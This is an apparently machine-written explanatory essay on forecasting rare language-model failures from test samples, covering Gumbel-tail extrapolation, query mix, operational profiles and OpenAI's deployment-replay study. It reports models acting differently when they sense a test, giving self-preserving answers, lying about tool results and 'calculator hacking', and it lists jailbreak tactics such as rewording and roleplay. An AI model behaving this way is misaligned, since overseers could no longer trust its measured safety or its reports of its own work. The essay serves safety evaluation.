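# Whether evaluation samples represent real use and real attacks when forecasting rare AI failures

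## What a forecast from test queries assumes

Companies test large language models, which are AI systems that reply to text with text, before release by sending them queries and checking the replies. Some failures are rare. For example, a model may refuse nearly every request for help with a chemical weapon but comply with a very few. To judge whether a release is safe, a developer has to estimate, from a limited set of test queries, how often the model will fail across all the queries it later receives. Like an opinion poll that uses a thousand interviews to estimate the views of millions of voters, this estimate is reliable only to the extent that the sample resembles the population.

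Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares thousands of test examples with billions of queries a day in real use. ChatGPT alone received over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A test of 1,000 queries includes one query for every 2.5 million of those daily messages. If none of the 1,000 produces a failure, the test rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 2.5 billion messages would produce 7.5 million failures a day. Direct testing lacks the statistical resolution to measure severe behaviours this rare, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

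Testing more queries cannot close a gap of that size, so researchers extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a method that uses a few hundred or a thousand test queries to predict how risky the riskiest query in a far larger set will be. They state the method's assumptions and measure its errors.

### Elicitation probability and the measures of risk

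A language model generates each reply partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal on most attempts and a harmful answer on a few. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that one sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For many queries this probability is small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word. When it instead generated 10,000 replies to each request by random sampling, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

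The *evaluation distribution* is the probability distribution from which the tester draws test queries, and the *deployment distribution* is that of the queries the released model receives. Averaging the elicitation probability over either one gives a *per-query rate*. The rate means little unless the distribution is specified, because the same model can have a low rate on homework questions and a high one on jailbreaks, which are queries worded to get around a model's refusals. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) recommends that developers state an expected rate before release and later compare it with what users encounter.

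*Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, it passes without a failure with probability 1 − pᵢ. All n pass with a probability equal to the product of those terms, which gives

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of no failure is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. This is easy to confuse with the expected number of failures, which is exactly one. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote and approximate the chance of at least one failure as the number of queries times the probability of failure per query, which gives 1. The approximation works well when that product is far below 1. At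 100,000 queries, for example, it gives 10%, while the true value is 9.5%.

*Worst-query risk* is the largest elicitation probability among the n queries. For a developer worried about misuse, this is the elicitation probability of the most effective jailbreak anyone has sent. Jones and colleagues also forecast the *behaviour frequency*, the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold such as 0.5.

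Two models can have the same per-query rate and aggregate risk but different worst-query risks. Suppose every query to model A has an elicitation probability of one in a million, while for model B one query in a million always produces the failure and the rest never do. Both have a per-query rate of one in a million and an aggregate risk of 63% over a million independent queries. But A's worst-query risk stays at one in a million, while B's rises to 1 once the bad query appears, because anyone who finds that query can repeat it and get the harmful answer every time.

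### The Gumbel-tail forecast step by step

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes measuring the probability of a single rare event from forecasting how risk grows with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues forecast this growth with a method called the *Gumbel-tail forecast*, which extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities in a test set to those expected in a much larger set.

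The tester begins by estimating p for each of m test queries and converting it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms throughout. The score rises with p, and it spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero. A probability of one in ten billion has a score of −3.14, one in 10,000 has −2.22 and one half has 0.37. A query that never produced a harmful reply in the test can still have a usable score, and this is how a test set without a single failure can say something about failures to come.

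The tester then ranks the scores and keeps the ten highest. Each of the ten needs an estimate of its survival probability S, the fraction of all queries that would score higher. For the highest of m scores the estimate is 1/(m + 1), for the second highest 2/(m + 1), and so on. Jones and colleagues do not state this rule in their text; Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred it from the published plot. An ordinary least-squares fit through the ten points gives a straight line,

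log S = aψ + b,

whose slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores.

What remains is to read the line beyond the data. Among n queries the top score should lie near the score that one query in n exceeds, so the tester sets S = 1/n. The line then gives −log n = aψ + b, and solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print this formula with the sign of b reversed, which does not follow from their preceding line; Schwarzer and Niekum print it as above. Converting the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives the forecast of worst-query risk. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw n elicitation probabilities at random and put them into the product formula. They use observed values for most of the distribution and the extrapolated line for its top end.

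Suppose the slope is −5 and the highest probability among 1,000 queries is 1 in 10,000, which is a score of −2.22. Going from 1,000 queries to a million adds log 1,000, or 6.91, to log n. Dividing that by 5 gives an increase of 1.38 in the score, to −0.84, which corresponds to a probability of about 10%. So if the best jailbreak in the test would have worked once in 10,000 tries, the forecast is that someone will send one that works about once in ten tries when there are a thousand times as many queries.

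The result is sensitive to the slope. From the same starting point, the formula gives these forecasts of worst-query risk:

| Number of queries | a = −4 | a = −5 | a = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.19% |
| 100,000 | 5.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 19% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 75% | 56% | 40% |

The method estimates the slope from only ten scores, so chance in the choice of test queries directly affects the forecast. Jones and colleagues list this as a limitation.

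The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its central theorem is that, for a wide range of starting distributions, the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three shapes, including the Gumbel distribution. Far out in the Gumbel's upper tail, the logarithm of the survival probability falls in a straight line with slope −1/β, where β is the distribution's scale. Jones and colleagues suggest by analogy why elicitation scores should follow this shape in particular. A model's average log-loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls predictably as training continues, and drawing more queries in search of a bad one is also a kind of optimisation. They offer this as intuition, and the evidence for the line is mostly that it fits their data. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the logarithm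 of the survival probability is not straight when scores follow a normal, lognormal or Pareto distribution, or one with an upper limit.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for harmful information about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries, all from the same instruction and each independently of the others. The simulated attackers were non-adaptive, meaning that no query depended on the results of earlier ones. The researchers divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each test set to forecast the worst-query risk of its deployment set, then compared the forecast with the actual maximum. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models underlying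 the two.

The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%, the figure in Anthropic's own summary. On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had a larger average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

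For safety, the direction of an error matters as much as its size, and the Gumbel-tail forecast did well on direction. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would be too low half the time. Even a forecast of the exact score that one query in n exceeds would be too low about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds it. Compared with that 63%, the Gumbel-tail forecast clearly erred on the side of caution. It also tended to be too high when the researchers used it to allocate computing power between two query-writing models, and there the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further.

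Most of these figures concern a narrow target, the probability that the model produces one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to what a developer wants to know. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by only 0.17 powers of ten on average. When the highest probability for any query was below one half in the test but above it in deployment, the forecast predicted the rise 75% of the time. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were off by 1.3 powers of ten on average. Aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

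The deployments in these experiments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, but one day of ChatGPT traffic is more than six orders of magnitude larger than a test of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, and they note that collecting billions of queries to check it would be intractable.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the Gumbel-tail forecast did worse on queries that real people had written. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts predicted a maximum 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest score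 among 2,050 others. They had split a single pool of 2,300 prompts into these two groups at random, so a difference in distribution cannot explain the shortfall.

Their analysis splits the error into parts that bias the forecast in different directions. The rule for assigning survival probabilities makes the forecast too high on average when the line uses ten points, which fits the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues observed. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. The danger is that a rare kind of query may be missing from the test set but present in deployment. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast is too low. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. Queries that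 one AI model wrote from one instruction probably include fewer of these rare kinds than queries from the public, which may be why the two studies disagree about the direction of the error.

### Same distribution, independent arrival, same behaviour

In all of these experiments, the researchers made test and deployment differ only in the number of queries. Applying a forecast to a released model requires three further assumptions. The deployed queries must follow the same distribution as the test queries. They must arrive independently, so that one query gives no information about the next. The model must also have the same elicitation probability for a given query in use as in the test. Each assumption can fail separately, and how much each one matters depends on the measure of risk.

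The expected number of failures does not need independence. Let Bᵢ equal 1 if reply i fails and 0 if it does not. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms depend on one another, so

expected failures = P(B₁ = 1) + … + P(Bₙ = 1) = n × per-query rate,

where the rate averages over the deployment distribution. No step multiplies one query's probability by another's. Imagine, as an extreme case, a hidden fault that with probability one in a million makes all of a million replies fail, and otherwise makes none of them fail. Each reply still fails with probability one in a million, and the expected number of failures is still one.

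Aggregate risk, by contrast, depends on whether queries fail independently. The product formula multiplies the chances that each query passes, which is valid only when the passes are independent. In the same example, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure, but the true chance is one in a million. When queries tend to fail together, as they do here, the forecast of aggregate risk is too high, although any failures come in bulk. Under any pattern of dependence, the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the expected number of failures. A developer who expects 0.001 failures over a model's lifetime can therefore put the aggregate risk at no more than 0.1%.

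Forecasting worst-query risk requires independence for a similar reason. Angell and colleagues write the probability that this risk exceeds a threshold τ as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of τ or less. Raising F(τ) to the nth power treats the queries as n independent draws. If a million deployed queries were copies of one another, their maximum elicitation probability would be that of a single draw, and the forecast would usually be far too high. Attackers who learn from each refusal can make the forecast too low, because they can reach a dangerous query much sooner than random sampling would.

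Every measure, including the expected count, depends on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in testing as in real use. An elicitation probability depends on the query, the model and the context in which the model answers. Jones and colleagues used this dependence in another part of their study, where they held multiple-choice questions fixed and tried about 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's developer places before the user's words. They forecast how probable a power-seeking or self-preserving answer would be under the worst of those prompts, and their forecasts missed by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the bell-curve method. A rate measured under one system prompt may therefore not hold under another. The assumption can also fail because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being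 tested. If a model behaves better when a query looks like a test, the tester measures lower elicitation probabilities than those in real use, and the forecast is too low even if the line fits well.

Even small differences between the distributions of test and deployment queries can matter. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and adding no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B had an elicitation probability of about one in eight million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for its most harmful rewording. A test set can therefore cover the right topics and still miss the phrasings that account for most of the risk. The same researchers' forecasts of worst-query risk on unseen queries from this material were reliable, but they had divided the rewordings between test and deployment at random, which made the two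 distributions equal in advance.

Jones and colleagues write that they studied only changes in the total number of queries, not shifts in the queries themselves between evaluation and deployment. They add that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model, and that users may put a model to new uses as its capabilities grow. They hope that past queries represent future ones for many kinds of risk, in which case a developer could build the test set from earlier usage or a small beta test. They acknowledge that data from a beta test do not account for changes over time.

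## When the mix of queries changes

A forecast made from test queries reflects the test's *query mix*, the share of each kind of query. If the mix changes after release, the failure rate changes too, even if the model stays the same.

To see by how much, sort all queries into kinds, such as homework help, medical questions and jailbreaks. Let kind k have a share wₖ of the traffic, and let rₖ be the average elicitation probability of queries of that kind. Then

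per-query rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …,

with one term for each kind and shares that add up to 1.

Suppose that queries of kind A fail once in a million and queries of kind B once in a hundred. If B makes up 0.1% of the traffic, the per-query rate is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 failures per million queries, 10 of which come from B. If B grows to 1% of the traffic, the rate rises to 101 per million. That is a ninefold increase, although 99% of the traffic is still of kind A. Over 10,000 independent queries, the chance of at least one failure goes from 10% to 64%.

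The change in the overall failure rate equals the change in B's share times the difference between the two kinds' failure rates. Even a large shift between kinds with similar rates therefore has little effect on the overall rate. If cooking questions replace half the homework questions and the model fails equally rarely on both, the forecast doesn't need to change. A developer mainly needs to know the shares of the few kinds on which the model fails often.

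Those kinds are also the easiest to miss. With B at 0.1% of traffic, a random test of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance (0.999 to the thousandth power) of containing no B at all. Even a tester who could measure every elicitation probability exactly would then report a rate of one in a million, which is 11 times too low, and could not detect the error from the data. Another 37% of tests would contain exactly one B query and give the right rate, and 18% would contain two and give nearly twice the true rate. Averaged over many tests, the estimate is still right.

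A tester who only counts failures is worse off, because 99% of such tests would show none. This tester would need about 272,000 random queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A tester who knew about kind B and tested it separately would need 299 queries for the same chance.

### Why worst-case forecasts suffer more

Leaving a kind of query out of the test can lower the estimated per-query failure rate by at most that kind's share of the traffic, because no kind can fail more than 100% of the time. A kind that makes up one query in 10,000 adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. Worst-query risk has no such limit, because a single query can set the maximum. As the number of deployed queries grows, they become almost certain to include the rare kind, while the test set stays the same size.

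The Gumbel-tail forecast is vulnerable to this because it relies on a straight line. With two kinds of query, the fraction of all queries that score above ψ is

S(ψ) = w_A S_A(ψ) + w_B S_B(ψ),

where S_A and S_B are the fractions within each kind. Even if log S_A and log S_B both fall in straight lines, the logarithm of their weighted sum does not. It follows the common kind at low scores, where that kind's large share counts most. At high scores it bends to follow whichever kind has the flatter line, or heavier tail, however small that kind's share. The ten highest scores from a modest test will usually lie before the bend.

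In the earlier example, the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is 1 in 10,000, and the slope is −6. Suppose that one query in 10,000 is now of a rare kind, that every query of this kind has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and that the line for this kind has a slope of −2. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no rare queries, in which case the tester fits the line to the common kind alone.

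| Number of queries | Forecast from the common kind alone | Worst-query risk with the rare kind included |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.31% |
| 100,000 | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% | 40% |
| 1 billion | 40% | 97% |

The two columns differ by less than a factor of two at 10,000 queries, so a check at that scale could easily pass, but they differ by a factor of seven at a million. Schwarzer and Niekum's prompt that occurs once in a hundred million is a more extreme case of the same problem.

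Once the riskiest query is of the rare kind, an increase in that kind's share has the same effect as an increase in traffic, because both add more such queries. If its share rises tenfold, the worst-query risk over a million queries goes from 40% to about 75%. Leaving the rare kind out of the evaluation sample causes a larger error than getting its share wrong.

### The operational profile

Software engineers dealt with this problem decades before language models existed. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) defined a program's *operational profile* as its inputs and their relative frequencies in use. In an example from Musa (1999), one kind of voice call makes up 18% of a telephone system's operations, another kind makes up 17%, and fax calls make up 15%. A language model's operational profile is its query mix.

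Musa and Ackerman tell testers to choose test cases in proportion to these frequencies and to continue until a statistical model shows, at the required confidence, that the failure rate has fallen to the target. If testers choose cases strictly at random from the profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field.

Testers often have good reason to depart from the profile. Repeating a common operation seldom reveals a new fault, so they limit repetition to save time. Musa and Ackerman call this testing compression. In their worked example the compression factor is two, so engineers divide the failure rate seen in the test by two to get the rate expected in operation.

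Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates two purposes of testing. Debug testing is meant to find faults so that engineers can remove them, and it favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use, to determine whether the remaining risk is low enough. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to a driving exam. A learner who stalls on half of all hill starts during practice will not stall on half of all journeys, because most journeys include few hill starts.

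The same holds for counts of faults. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. The number of faults a tester has fixed is therefore little evidence of reliability, because it counts every fault equally, while users trigger some faults far more often than others. A red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, can produce a long list of successful jailbreaks with the same limitation.

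Rare faults still matter, however, when a program is widely used. If one copy of a program triggers a fault every 5,000 years, 5,000 copies together trigger it about once a year. A company whose model answers billions of queries a day cannot dismiss a fault just because a single user would almost never encounter it.

Zhao calculates the probability of failure by multiplying each possible input's frequency in use by 1 if the program fails on it and by 0 if it does not, then adding up the results. For a language model, the elicitation probability replaces the 1 or 0. Grouping the inputs by kind then gives the share-times-rate formula.

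In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) present HIP-LLM, a method that applies the operational profile, or the mix of queries in actual use, to language models. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given profile. In their view, a benchmark (a fixed, scored set of test questions) cannot measure this when its mix of questions differs from the mix users send. Taking a plain average over a benchmark's questions amounts to assuming that each topic has the same share of user queries as of benchmark questions.

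Zhao, who also helped develop HIP-LLM, describes an example from that work. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, and changing only the assumed mix of the two substantially changed the model's inferred reliability. By simple arithmetic, if 90% of a user's tasks resemble the easier set, the expected score is 87%, and the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 26%, assuming the tasks are independent. If 90% resemble the harder set, the expected score is 59% and the chance of ten in a row is 0.5%. The HIP-LLM team chose its assumed mixes for illustration and did not measure them, so the example shows how sensitive reliability is to the mix, but not what any real mix is.

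### What a clean test says about other queries

Many safety tests find no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what such a result establishes. Suppose the tester draws queries from a distribution Q, and queries in deployment come from a distribution P. A test with no failures limits the failure rate under Q. For example, no failures in 520 queries puts that rate below 0.57% at 95% confidence. But without an assumption that links P to Q, the result places no upper limit on the failure rate under P.

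The proof uses a hypothetical model that fails on every query in one region and on no others. If Q gives that region almost no probability and P gives it nearly all, the test will almost certainly find no failures, yet the deployed model will fail on almost every query. A larger test drawn from Q does not solve this, because for any test size there is a region so improbable under Q that the test will almost certainly miss it.

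No real deployment looks like this, but the case shows how much depends on the assumption linking the test to deployment. One possible assumption is that no query is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test. The deployed rate is then at most c times the test rate, because each term in the average grows by at most a factor of c. With c equal to 10, an upper limit of 0.57% on the test rate becomes 5.7% for deployment. If deployment includes a kind of query that the test could never have produced, no finite c exists and this method gives no limit. Reweighting the test results can correct for known differences in how common each kind of query is, but it also requires the test to include every kind that matters.

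Kaur works for APIsec, a security vendor. Readers may want to keep this in mind when Kaur discusses how well public safety benchmarks represent real use. It doesn't affect the proof, which anyone can check.

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. She measured similarity in two ways, one based on distinctive words and the other on a neural network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the user queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the user queries, so using both does not ensure good coverage.

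Kaur notes that the conversations are a sample of ordinary use, while adversarial benchmarks are meant to differ from ordinary use. AdvBench could be far from ordinary queries and still be close to what real attackers send. Nobody can check this because, to Kaur's knowledge, no large public collection of real attack traffic exists. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the current benchmarks.

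The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are only a rough stand-in for the queries that a commercial assistant receives. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) describe the dataset as evaluation traffic, because it comes from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where people go to probe and compare models. The traffic includes heavy use for sexual roleplay and jailbreaks. Text similarity is also a poor guide to risk, since changing a few words in a query can greatly change its elicitation probability, and queries with no words in common can have the same one. The distances therefore give reason to doubt that the benchmarks represent ordinary use, but they cannot be used to calculate the error in the forecast rate.

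### How the mix moves from model to model

Zeng and colleagues also found direct evidence that different models receive different queries. They studied 777,453 English conversations from the same collection, which dates from April to August 2023 and covers 25 models. An automatic moderation system had labelled every message, and they counted the conversations in which it flagged a user's message for harassment or hate. Among the 24 models with at least 2,000 conversations, the share of conversations flagged varied 13-fold, from 0.54% for Anthropic's Claude 1 to 7.21% for a small open model called FastChat-T5.

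Most of what the researchers call user hostility was probably not abuse aimed at the assistant. About four-fifths of the flagged messages did not match the researchers' list of hostile phrases. In a sample of 223 of these unmatched messages, only 8.1% were directed at the assistant, and most of the rest asked for toxic content such as racist jokes. This makes the finding more relevant to forecasting harmful replies, since such requests are the ones likely to produce them.

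A model could receive more hostile messages because it provokes its users or because it attracts hostile users. To separate these explanations, Zeng and colleagues looked at each user's first message, which the model cannot have provoked. The share of hostile first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, while the share of hostile messages after a reply ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. Most of the difference between models was therefore present before they replied.

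The 36-fold range in first messages is less reliable than it looks, because the lowest figure rests on six flagged messages and some users sent identical openings many times. Removing the duplicates cuts the range to 15-fold, still wider than the roughly sevenfold range after a reply. The data also do not show whether different people used each model or the same people wrote differently to different models. The distinction does not matter for forecasting, because the queries differ between models either way.

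These models are old, and Zeng and colleagues warn against treating the rates as typical of deployed products. The mix of queries probably still depends partly on a model's reputation, though. A developer who reuses an earlier model's query mix, for instance by replaying its traffic, gets queries from the people that model attracted. If a new model becomes known for answering requests that others refuse, it may attract more of them. These requests would then have both a larger share and a higher failure rate, and doubling both would quadruple their contribution to the overall failure rate. An average share also hides differences between individual users, a few of whom may send most of the hostile queries.

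### The same request in other words

The share-times-rate formula can be misleading even when every share is correct. The rate for a kind of query is an average over all the ways people word it, and the wording can change even when the topic doesn't. Zhao treats this as a separate part of a reliability assessment, covering how often a model succeeds across the wordings real users choose for the same task.

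The rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues found large jumps for more than one model and request. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 for Microsoft's Phi-4, and from zero to 14% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

Picking the worst of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate, because it favours estimates that are too high by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore checked the result by sampling replies directly. For 100 of the requests, they generated 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. These are the shares of requests that received at least one harmful reply:

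| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is real, but the experiment does not measure how often people use the worst wordings, which affects the average rate. Suppose users choose equally among 25 wordings of a request, one with an elicitation probability of 28% and the others with almost none. The average is then 1.1%. A test that includes one wording at random will miss the dangerous one 24 times out of 25 and give an estimate near zero. The estimate is right on average but usually too low, as it was for the small test that contained no queries of kind B.

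To test their forecasts of worst-query risk, Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to the evaluation set and 70% to the deployment set. They describe no step to keep rewordings of the same request together. Without one, versions of the same request would almost certainly appear in both sets, because each request had 25 rewordings. The chance that even one of the 309 requests had no version in the evaluation set is only about 4%.

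The experiment therefore tested whether a forecast holds for new wordings of familiar requests. A harder test would put all 25 versions of a request in the same set, so that the deployment set contained requests the evaluation set did not cover. Real users will make such requests, and the accuracy of the forecasts on them is unknown.

### Which way the forecast errs

The direction of the error depends on which kinds of query the test set contains too many or too few of. The A/B example gives a sense of the sizes involved:

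| Test set | Measured rate per million queries | If B is 0.1% of traffic | If B is 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1 | 11 times too low | 101 times too low |
| 0.1% B | 11 | correct | 9 times too low |
| Half B | 5,000 | 455 times too high | 50 times too high |
| Only B | 10,000 | 909 times too high | 99 times too high |

A test set of hard or adversarial queries will normally overstate the failure rate in ordinary use, often by a large factor. A cautious developer may find that acceptable, but it becomes a problem when someone multiplies the benchmark's failure rate by the number of daily users and reports the result as the expected number of harmful replies. A test set that leaves out a kind of query on which the model often fails will understate the rate, and this error is hard to notice because the test results look good.

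Public benchmarks are a partial exception to the rule that hard tests overstate failure rates. A model can learn to refuse the phrasings in a well-known test without becoming safer in general. Kaur points to published attacks that get past such refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as roleplay. If real attackers use these variants and the benchmark omits them, a test that looks severe can understate the failure rate on attack traffic.

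The same adversarial test set can therefore overstate the per-query rate, because ordinary users send few such requests, and understate the worst-query risk, because somebody among millions of users will send a kind of attack that the test lacks. To reveal the second error, Kaur recommends that developers also report how often attacks from families outside the main test succeed.

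## Replaying past traffic through a new model

A company that already runs a chatbot has a record of the queries people send it, so it does not have to guess the query mix when it tests the next version. In *deployment simulation*, the tester replays past user conversations with the new model's answer in place of the old one, and uses the failure rate among the new answers to forecast the rate after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the method and checks its forecasts for three model releases against what happened.

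### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose people are using model Y and the company is about to release model X. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y and cut off each conversation after the chosen message. Model X then writes the next reply in an environment meant to resemble the live product.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the company did not already track. The researchers add any they want to track to their list and write a grading instruction for each category. They freeze the instructions, and another AI model uses them to grade the replies. The forecast for each category is the share of replies that fail in it. After X's release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of X's real conversations, so a gap between the two rates cannot come from a change in the definition of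 a failure.

Unlike the Gumbel-tail forecast, this method counts failures and does not extrapolate. If 24 of 200,000 replayed replies show a behaviour, the forecast is 12 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 2.4 per 100,000. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the lowest rate these experiments could measure at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

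Each replay stops after one reply, but in real use the reply affects what the user writes next, and a conversation can go wrong gradually. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

### The conversations and the behaviours

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's rules forbid or restrict, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

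The researchers used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, outside software that calls the models, and the coding agent Codex. They applied the same filters to the forecasts and the outcomes, so the comparison between them is fair, but it gives no direct evidence about the omitted traffic. If people who plan to misuse a model tend to choose temporary chats or withhold their data, misuse across the whole service will be more common than the forecast suggests.

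OpenAI studied its own models and traffic, chose the categories, and supplied the grader, GPT-5 Thinking. Nobody outside the company can repeat the main study on the same private data. The paper does report its failures in detail, including some large ones.

### Forecast and outcome

GPT-5.4 is the most informative of the three releases because the researchers fixed their forecasts for it before they looked at the outcomes. The table shows incidents per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 categories, including those with the best and worst forecasts.

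| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

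The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate only about three times too low.

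Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, seven were too high and one matched the observed rate. All nine that were off by more than a factor of 1.5 were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety forecast.

Across all three releases, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast gets a high correlation, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay so from one model to the next. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing changes. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for each.

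The researchers had registered a formal test of whether the simulation would beat the previous model's rates. It scored each forecast by how surprising the forecast made the outcome. For a rare behaviour with forecast rate p and observed rate q, the score per reply is close to

loss = p − q log p,

which is lowest when p equals q. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the test found no overall gain (p = 0.66, where this p is the usual measure of statistical significance).

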